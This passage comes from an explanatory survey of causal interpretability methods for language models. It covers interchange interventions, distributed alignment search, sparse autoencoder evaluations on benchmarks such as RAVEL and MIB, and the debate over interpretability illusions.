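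The algorithm's causal graph has arrows from the ones digits to $C$ and $S_0$, and from $C$ and the tens digits to $S_1$. For 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so $S_0 = 2$, $C = 1$ and $S_1 = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. Correct answers alone don't show that the model uses a carry, because a memorised table of sums would produce the same answers.

To test for a carry, the researcher has to guess where the model stores it, say in the residual stream at the last token after layer 10, and choose a second input with a different carry, such as 30 + 47. In the algorithm, the researcher keeps the digits of 17 + 25 but sets $C$ to 0, its value for 30 + 47, which changes the answer from 42 to 32. In the network, the researcher runs 30 + 47, saves the activation at the proposed site, and pastes it into the same site in the run on 17 + 25. If the site holds the carry and nothing else that affects the answer, the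 network should output 32. This operation is called an interchange intervention, whether it is done on the algorithm or the network.

In the network, this is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm also predicts an exact output of 32, which neither run would give by itself. An output of 42 would mean that the swap changed nothing important, 77 would suggest that the site held the whole answer, and 37 would suggest that it held both ones digits, not just the carry.

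One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\, N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = A_{C \leftarrow C(s)}(b) \,\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The network is $N$, the proposed site is $Z$ and the algorithm is $A$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

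The score depends heavily on which pairs are used. With random digits, 45% of problems have a carry, so two random problems have the same carry 50.5% of the time. For those pairs the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing would still score 50.5%. A fair test therefore needs enough pairs with different carries, preferably scored separately.

### Learning where a variable is stored

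A network doesn't have to keep each variable in its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network rotates the point given by its two inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, and outputs "true" if those values add up to more than 1.8.

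When p is false and q is true, the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94). When both are true, they are (0.60, 1.28). Setting p to true in the first case should make the output true. But copying the first neuron's value from the second case gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays false. If you undo the rotation first, the two activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is true, as predicted.

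In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen layer and token.
2. Rotate both activations with the same matrix.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source.
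4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the predicted output becomes more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After training on many pairs, measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that parts of them can be matched to variables. Only the $k$ swapped directions affect the result. If they form the columns of a matrix $R$, the new activation is

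$$h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b).$$

With $k = 1$, $R$ is a single concept direction, and the formula describes the same transplant that researchers use to test a probe's direction. A probe is trained only to separate problems with a carry from problems without one, whereas DAS is trained to find a direction that changes the answer in the predicted way when the value along it is swapped. DAS produces a direction or subspace for a named concept, as concept reading does, and every training step is a causal experiment, as in mechanism analysis.

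With larger $k$, only the subspace as a whole has a meaning. Rotating the $k$ axes within the subspace leaves $RR^\top$ unchanged, so the intervention stays the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a more general version that also covers nonlinear changes of coordinates within a block. Assigning a meaning to one axis of a DAS subspace would therefore need separate evidence.

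The researcher must first supply the algorithm, pairs of inputs on which it makes distinctive predictions, a layer and token, and the size $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes the need to supply $k$ by learning it together with the rotation.

### A perfect score can still mislead

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network they had trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. DAS found subspaces for those two intermediate results with an IIA of up to 100%, while matching them to groups of neurons gave at most 73%. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its IIA was about 50%, no better than chance. These scores come from the training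 pairs. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports an IIA of 99.7% for DAS on new pairs in a similar network.

The second experiment used BERT, an early language model, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the hypothesised variable was whether one word implies the other. DAS again reached 100%. But a second search split the subspace into separate parts for the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. So BERT may simply store both words there and work out how they are related later. Even a perfect IIA doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that point. (A flexible enough search can also succeed on a variable that the network doesn't use at all.)

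DAS also doesn't match the steps between variables to parts of the network. For example, it can find a subspace for the carry without showing which heads or neurons computed it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter standard that also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to some part of the network.

### Looking for an actual carry

Chang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to add four-bit binary numbers and found carries in it using DAS, with an average IIA of 99.1% for the three internal carries. But the network's design nearly guarantees that it represents carries. It reads one pair of bits at a time, starting from the right, and passes only a vector of 16 numbers to the next step, so the vector has to contain the carry.

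Transformers have no such bottleneck, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that Boundless DAS failed on four-digit addition in two checkpoints of a language model. The test used pairs of problems that differed in the carry into the tens or hundreds column. The selected subspaces took up about half of all dimensions, yet the swaps gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The scores were just as poor on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so poor generalisation doesn't explain the failure.

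The model might still have a carry that is spread over several tokens, encoded nonlinearly, or located in a layer the search missed. In general, a low IIA rejects a combination of algorithm, site and type of alignment map, but doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

### Six months after August

The search was much more successful for a different kind of addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, so the model might move six places around the circle. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February.

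Feucht and colleagues first used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, all at the last token. They did the same for weekdays, for hours on a 24-hour clock and for ordinary addition. Each task had 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs, all from questions the model answered correctly. The table shows the IIA on the test pairs at layer 18, measured just before the MLP block for the two inputs and just after it for the answer.

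| Task | Starting value | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points. This suggests that the block combines the two inputs into an answer.

These scores can't show which algorithm the model uses, because both algorithms have the same three variables and predict the same result for every swap. They differ only in whether there is an intermediate sum. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they should look the same if the model uses a circle of months but different if it adds ordinary numbers.

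Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from month questions into unrelated addition problems. Copying from "six months after August" made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high), and none gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though both correspond to September. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a month question, produced February. Swaps in this direction worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

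The sum also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when it was higher. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In many cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month.

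The next step was to find which neurons write the answer subspace, using the same kind of tracing that researchers use for a probe's direction. In the layer-18 MLP block, 28 neurons (0.2%) had output directions that overlapped unusually strongly with the subspace for addition. Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a cycle of 10, for example, responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24.

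This is the best example so far of DAS and component analysis working together, and it also shows how concept reading can suggest the wrong algorithm. Probes found a circle of months at the token for the starting month, but at the last token they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. The circle may still help to turn the sum into a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. They studied only one model, and they can't fully explain why the sums for weekdays matched their predictions only if Monday counted as 5.

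### Who believes the cup holds coffee?

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested a longer algorithm in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. In the hypothesized algorithm, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. It stores the character and container labels alongside the matching drink. When asked the question, it uses those two labels to find the right drink's label, then uses that to fetch the drink's name.

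The test of the final step works like the carry example. In the base story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the final token's activation from the second story into the base story. If the activation contains the drink's name, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

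Copying between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and copying after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to hold a label first and replace it with the name between layers 52 and 56. Similar swaps for the earlier steps located order labels at the character and container tokens in layers 20 to 34 and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

Other stories include a sentence stating that one character can see what the other does. The researchers could make the model answer as if the character had been watching by copying the activations of that sentence in layers 10 to 23, or those of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone, but copying both sets of activations did. This makes sense if the later tokens find the sentence by matching a label stored in both places, since changing only one copy of the label breaks the match.

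In these experiments, Prakash and colleagues swapped whole activations, then found smaller subspaces by learning which of the activations' main directions of variation to include. They did not use DAS. Each experiment had only eighty cases, but effects this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

I would put less weight on the word "beliefs". When neither character can see the other, the question is mostly about who filled which container with what. Only the visibility stories require the model to work out what one character knows about the other's actions, and the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves in those stories.

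### Narrowing the search

DAS requires learning a new rotation for every site tested. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained one at every layer and every position in its sentence templates. Feucht and colleagues looked at only one token, but they tested two sites in each of 32 layers, with eight subspace sizes and three variables, or about 1,500 training runs for the months task alone.

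Chang and colleagues designed PLOT to find promising sites before training any rotation. PLOT first records how swapping each variable in the algorithm changes the output. In the carry example, setting $C$ to 0 moves probability from 42 to 32. PLOT then uses the same input pairs to swap each candidate site in the network, such as a whole layer, and records how the output changes. A layer is a good candidate if swapping it also moves probability from 42 to 32, but not if the swap produces 77.

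PLOT compares all the variables with all the sites at once using optimal transport, a method for distributing weight from one set of points over another so that the total weighted mismatch is as small as possible. Each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute over the sites, and its mismatch with a site is larger the more their effects differ. In the version for language models, irrelevant sites can receive almost no weight. PLOT tests the sites with the most weight on separate pairs and picks the one with the highest IIA. It can then repeat the matching on smaller parts of that site, or pass the site to DAS.

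The main test ran Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions about colours. The algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then its letter. The table shows the IIA for each variable on test pairs, averaged over five runs, and the total time.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT, then DAS at the chosen layers | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
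| PLOT alone, in two stages | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |

Using PLOT to choose the layers made DAS about 20 times faster and lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. PLOT is less impressive on its own, because a simpler method (last row), which learns which of the activations' main directions to swap, did almost as well as PLOT alone in less than a quarter of the time. PLOT therefore seems most useful as a first step before DAS. The time saved could be larger in practice, because all these searches covered only the final token, and searching other tokens too would make full DAS much slower.

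### Sorting inputs by whether the algorithm fits

An IIA of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and fails on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by sorting the inputs. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, find a candidate site with DAS or whole-activation patching, and test swaps between pairs of inputs. Two inputs are compatible if swaps in both directions give the output the hypothesis predicts. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are compatible, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

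They first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C". They began with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found an early site that seemed to hold the answer, with an IIA of about 78%. Sorting produced one group in which "A and B" was always false and another in which it was always true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is simply C, so a site that contains only C looks as if it contains the answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is "true" regardless of C, so swapping C makes no difference. The groups therefore showed that the hypothesis needed "A and B" as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure for that variable separated A from B and recovered the whole algorithm.

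The second test was on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were compatible. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for those in the middle, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found by hand. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features picked out new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%. These results show where the positional algorithm applies, but not what the model does for the middle statements.

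High scores within a group can also be uninformative. In the third test, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was only 14.3%. After sorting, one group consisted mainly of English-speaking cities and another mainly of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would still score highly. Li and colleagues therefore consider the subspace a failure because it doesn't represent language in general.

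### Where the algorithm comes from

PLOT and sorting both still need a hypothesis. PLOT matches whatever variables it is given, and sorting can refine an algorithm only if the first attempt is at least partly right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. It suits arithmetic and short templated stories, where a person can write down a few plausible algorithms and construct inputs that tell them apart. For a concept such as toxicity or harmful intent, it is much less clear what the intermediate variables should be or what exact output a swap should produce.

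Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements instead. They prove this is possible under certain assumptions, chiefly that the causal connections between the measured variables have a low-rank structure. The learned variables would have no names, so someone would still have to work out what they mean.

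## Do unsupervised features isolate known causal variables?

Unlike DAS, sparse autoencoders learn their features without examples of how swapping a feature between inputs should change the answer. Researchers hope the features will still correspond to the variables a model uses. They can test this on a variable whose role is already clear. They pick the features that match it, swap only those between two inputs, and check whether the intended attribute changes while the others stay the same.

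### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for this test, covering five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test a set of features proposed for "country", a researcher runs the model on a prompt about Paris but sets those features to the values they take on a prompt about Tokyo. If the features isolate country, the model should answer Japan when asked which country Paris is in, but still answer Europe when asked for its continent.

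The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Two useless methods can score about 50% on this measure. If the model answers every question correctly, a swap that does nothing gets 0% for cause and 100% for isolation. A swap that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect gets 100% for cause and 0% for isolation.

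In Llama2-7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on entities not in the training data, compared with 40.5% for swapping the whole activation. A learned selection of the activation's raw dimensions scored 52.2%, DAS scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS trained for both isolation and cause scored 60.1%. A perfect score may be impossible, because none of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

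This comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose its features by training a classifier to predict the attribute, but chose the raw dimensions by testing the effect of swapping them. The SAE's low score could therefore come from poor features or from a poor way of choosing them.

### Learning which features to swap

Later studies choose both kinds of unit in the same way, with a learned mask. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give each feature a trainable number $m_i$ and set the feature to

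$$f_i = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\bigr)\, f_i^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i^{\text{source}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the $m_i$ to make the desired answer more likely, and gradually lowers the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$, a feature with $m_i = 2$ takes 88% of its value from the source and one with $m_i = -0.5$ takes 38%. At $T = 0.1$, these shares are almost 100% and 1%, so the mask ends up either swapping a feature or leaving it alone.

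Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. After the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero), DAS scored 94% for country and 96% for continent, while raw dimensions scored 71% and 72%. The best SAE, from OpenAI, scored 73% on both, and the other three scored between 43% and 59%.

The tie between raw dimensions and the best SAE is less informative than it looks, because neither method seems to have separated country from continent at all. The mask swapped 89% of the raw dimensions to change the country and only 12% to change the continent. In both cases the model gave the right country at least 96% of the time but the right continent less than half of the time. Swapping every dimension in the first case and none in the second would give roughly the same results, if almost half of the city pairs share a continent. The best SAE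 had the same pattern. However, DAS shows that the two attributes were separable in the same activations.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a less restrictive test of SAEs. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The variables are the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. To change a variable's value, their method searched for a few features to remove and a few to add from a run with the desired value. It searched separately for each prompt, so the features used for a variable could differ between prompts, and nobody had to interpret them.

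SAE features still gave less control than a dictionary built from labels for the three variables. SAEs trained on sentences from this task needed fewer changes than those trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues found two faults in the task-specific SAEs and reproduced both in toy models. When two relevant concepts appeared in the same activation, the SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. It also tended to split a binary concept into many features without clear meanings.

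### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its ARC (Easy) task uses school science questions with four options. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. To tell these variables apart, some pairs of inputs differ in both position and letter. Suppose the options in the base question are labelled A to D, and the correct option in the other question is second and labelled Q. Swapping in that option's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its letter should make it answer Q.

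The benchmark also includes the city attributes from RAVEL and the carry in two-digit addition. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The SAEs were public, and other groups had trained them on the same models.

| Variable | DAS | Masked raw dimensions | Masked SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
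| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's language, Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |

Averaged over layers, SAE features scored below raw dimensions on every variable here. Results were similar for the city attributes in Llama-3.1, where SAE features scored 64%, 50% and 55% and raw dimensions scored 68%, 53% and 58%. The benchmark balances swaps that should change the answer with swaps that shouldn't, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50% on the city attributes. For country, SAE features did almost no better than that, and DAS did only a little better.

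The carry results are a poor test of SAEs, because no method did well. In Gemma-2, which tokenizes each digit separately, every method was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may encode it nonlinearly. Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to sums in cycles of different lengths, so it is plausible that the model adds in some other way.

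A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop then invited other researchers to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered this part of the competition, with two versions of DAS that pass the features through nonlinear functions during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the average scores from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. The more flexible version, which included a small neural network, did about the same. On multiple-choice questions about colours, it raised the score for answer position from 77 to 81.

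The simpler version scored 53 on the carry, compared with 54 for DAS, and the team didn't submit a result for the other version. The gains on the city attributes show that a featuriser can score higher than DAS there, which makes the SAE scores look worse. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featuriser may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so the gains need further checks.

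### Is the comparison fair to sparse autoencoders?

Unlike SAEs, DAS is trained on the target variable, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point. A DAS subspace is fitted to one variable, while the same SAE is supposed to work for thousands, so an SAE that does worse than DAS hasn't necessarily failed.

This doesn't explain why SAE features perform worse than raw dimensions. Both masks are trained on the same examples, and nobody trained the raw dimensions to be interpretable. The SAE mask may be harder to train, because a dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Mueller and colleagues did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

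A second reply is that an SAE may split a variable over many features, and this does happen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used masks to find the features for a city's country in three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. The masks selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features. Many of these may contribute little, since 40% to 59% had measurable effects in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts.

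But splitting alone shouldn't lower a score on these benchmarks, because a mask can select as many features as it needs. It can do so when some of the features also carry another variable, or fire so rarely that training can't determine whether the mask should include them. Splitting hurts interpretability more, because even if thousands of features together isolated "country" perfectly, nobody could read them as an explanation.

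The third reply concerns reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues point out that translating an activation into SAE features and back loses information unless the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly. Chaudhary and Geiger measured this loss by replacing GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions, without swapping any features. At layer 1, one SAE preserved only about half of the model's knowledge of the cities, which could explain its poor score. OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% but still failed to separate country from continent.

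In MIB's answer-position results, masked SAE features also scored lower than swapping the whole activation. At the best layer, the scores were 70% versus 74% in Gemma-2 and 67% versus 72% in Llama-3.1. A mask that selected every SAE feature would transfer everything the dictionary represents, so it should score close to a whole-activation swap. The shortfall probably comes from information missing from the dictionary, imperfect training of the mask, or both.

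I think these replies weaken the case for judging SAEs against DAS, but not the finding that SAEs fail to beat raw dimensions. That finding applies to a few variables and to public SAEs for models of up to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't rule out that a better dictionary could isolate causal variables.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

The benchmarks swap whole groups of features. A single feature can also have a clear description and still affect the output in unexpected ways. Hoang and colleagues measured this by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how all the logits changed each time. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the consistency of the feature's effect over $n$ contexts is

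$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

With only two possible tokens, the changes $(-2, 1)$ and $(-4, 2)$ have a cosine of 1, because they differ only in size. The changes $(-2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ have a cosine of 0, so knowing the effect in one context wouldn't help predict it in the other.

Of the "country" features with enough data, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three SAEs had one consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36% had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and most of the rest had no clear pattern.

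The measure is strict because it compares changes over the whole vocabulary. A feature that always supports "France" could count as inconsistent if removing it boosts "Spain" in one prompt and "Europe" in another. The low counts show that one direction in the output rarely summarises what a feature does, but these features may still have dependable effects on particular answers.

Hoang and colleagues also looked for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. These features were active in almost every example of a task, and some strongly affected performance. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which trigger words. Removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

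Yet only 3 of the 239 features selected across tasks and SAEs had a consistent direction of effect. One would expect this of a copying feature, which has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such a feature may play the same role every time but not work as a fixed steering vector. These results come from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

Features that respond to a single word should be much easier to check, because their expected effect is obvious. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features in seven combinations of model and SAE, covering 208 layers. In 178 of these layers, removal significantly lowered the logit of the feature's own word, but the effects were often small. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, only 13% of removals changed the logit by more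 than 0.1, compared with 58% for numbers and digits.

The effect also depended on who had trained the SAE. When a feature from the LlamaScope family of SAEs was removed, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Features from two other families, tested on the same base model, were harder to replace. The type of activation function didn't explain the difference, so Cho and colleagues suspect some other part of the training recipe. If they are right, how necessary a feature appears to be depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

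A feature can point in nearly the same direction as a concept and still never fire when that concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a toy network whose true concept directions were known. Each of the 22 concepts that the network represented well had a matching feature with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching features never fired when their concept was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one.

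The sign explains some of these cases. If a network stores two concepts in opposite directions along one line, a single feature matches both but fires for only one, so it can't detect the other concept, although its direction can still be used to steer it. When Bal tried a real SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a close match. One of those seven features was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

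### Do discovery scores predict the effects of interventions?

People usually find SAE features by checking how their activations vary with a concept, then use them for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this check is a poor predictor of what those interventions will do. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, $(x, x)$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, which suggests that raising that entry by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone does not change the output. Ordinary data cannot reveal this, because the two entries never differ.

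The gradient estimate used in attribution patching can reveal it, because a gradient measures how the model would respond even to changes that never occur naturally. In the example, the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the predicted effect of changing the first entry is zero.

Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients and probes on GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. When ablating a single feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while probes did so in only 17% to 35%.

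The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that fires only earlier in the prompt. The comparison counts these predictions as misses, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that the probes usually predict the wrong direction. The probes also overestimated effect sizes. For the features with the largest probe weights, the typical effect of a small steering step was less than a hundredth of what the probe implied.

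Gradient predictions of steering's effect almost always had the right sign when steering was as strong as a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, most predictions were off by more than half the size of the actual effect.

Which features people select also depends on how they score them. In every combination of model and task, feature sets chosen by gradient had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. This may help explain the SAE's low score in the original RAVEL study, which chose features with a classifier. It can't explain the MIB results, because the masks there were trained directly on swaps.

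Gradient scores also measure a feature's effect on only one answer. Features with a large effect on the model's answer about the language people speak in Turkey might also change its answers about the country's capital or continent. To find features that isolate a variable, the selection method would have to penalise effects on other attributes, as the isolation-trained version of DAS does.

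## Can an intervention succeed on a variable the network does not use?

A search for the subspace where a network stores a variable can find directions that the network never uses to carry it. This can happen because the search picks whichever directions produce the right answers when their values are swapped between inputs. A successful swap is still the usual evidence that the network stores the variable in that subspace.

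### Joining an idle direction to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −1 on the base input and 1 on the source input, but no later layer reads it, so it is idle. The second can change the output, but it is dormant, because it equals 0 on every input. Swapping either entry alone does nothing. Now swap the part of the activation along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the base activation becomes

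$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\, v = (0, 1).$$

The dormant entry is now 1, a value it never takes on real inputs, and this changes the output. The idle entry determined only the size of the move. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal stores the variable.

MLP blocks have many directions that the rest of the network does not use. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix produces only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on later computation.

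Makelov and colleagues tested this on the task they later used for SAEs, in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something. The variable was whether the giver's name, which appears twice, is first mentioned before or after the recipient's. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, while the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to hold the variable.

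The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit gap between the correct name and the other one. A value of 100% means the swap closed the gap on average, and a negative value means the gap grew. For the residual stream, the idle part is the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three main name-reading heads.

| What the researchers swapped | Layer-8 MLP neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
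|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its idle part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the direction's idle part barely weakens its effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP block. Swapping the block's whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. So the success of such a swap is very weak evidence of what the block has learned.

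They expect to find directions like this in most MLP blocks that lie between a component that writes some information and one that reads it. In GPT-2 XL, they found single directions in MLP blocks that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, and the effect vanished when they removed the direction's idle part. They showed that such swaps are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one block's weights. ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, perhaps because it opens a dormant pathway there.

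### Is it really an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that even a good direction will usually have an idle part, because inputs can make activations vary along directions that later weights do not read.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals $x$, and the third value carries the input to the output. If $x$ is 1 and you swap in the third value from a run with $x = 5$, the output becomes 5. But if you first remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the output rises only to 1.8. The direction therefore seems to fail the test, even though both sides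 consider it faithful.

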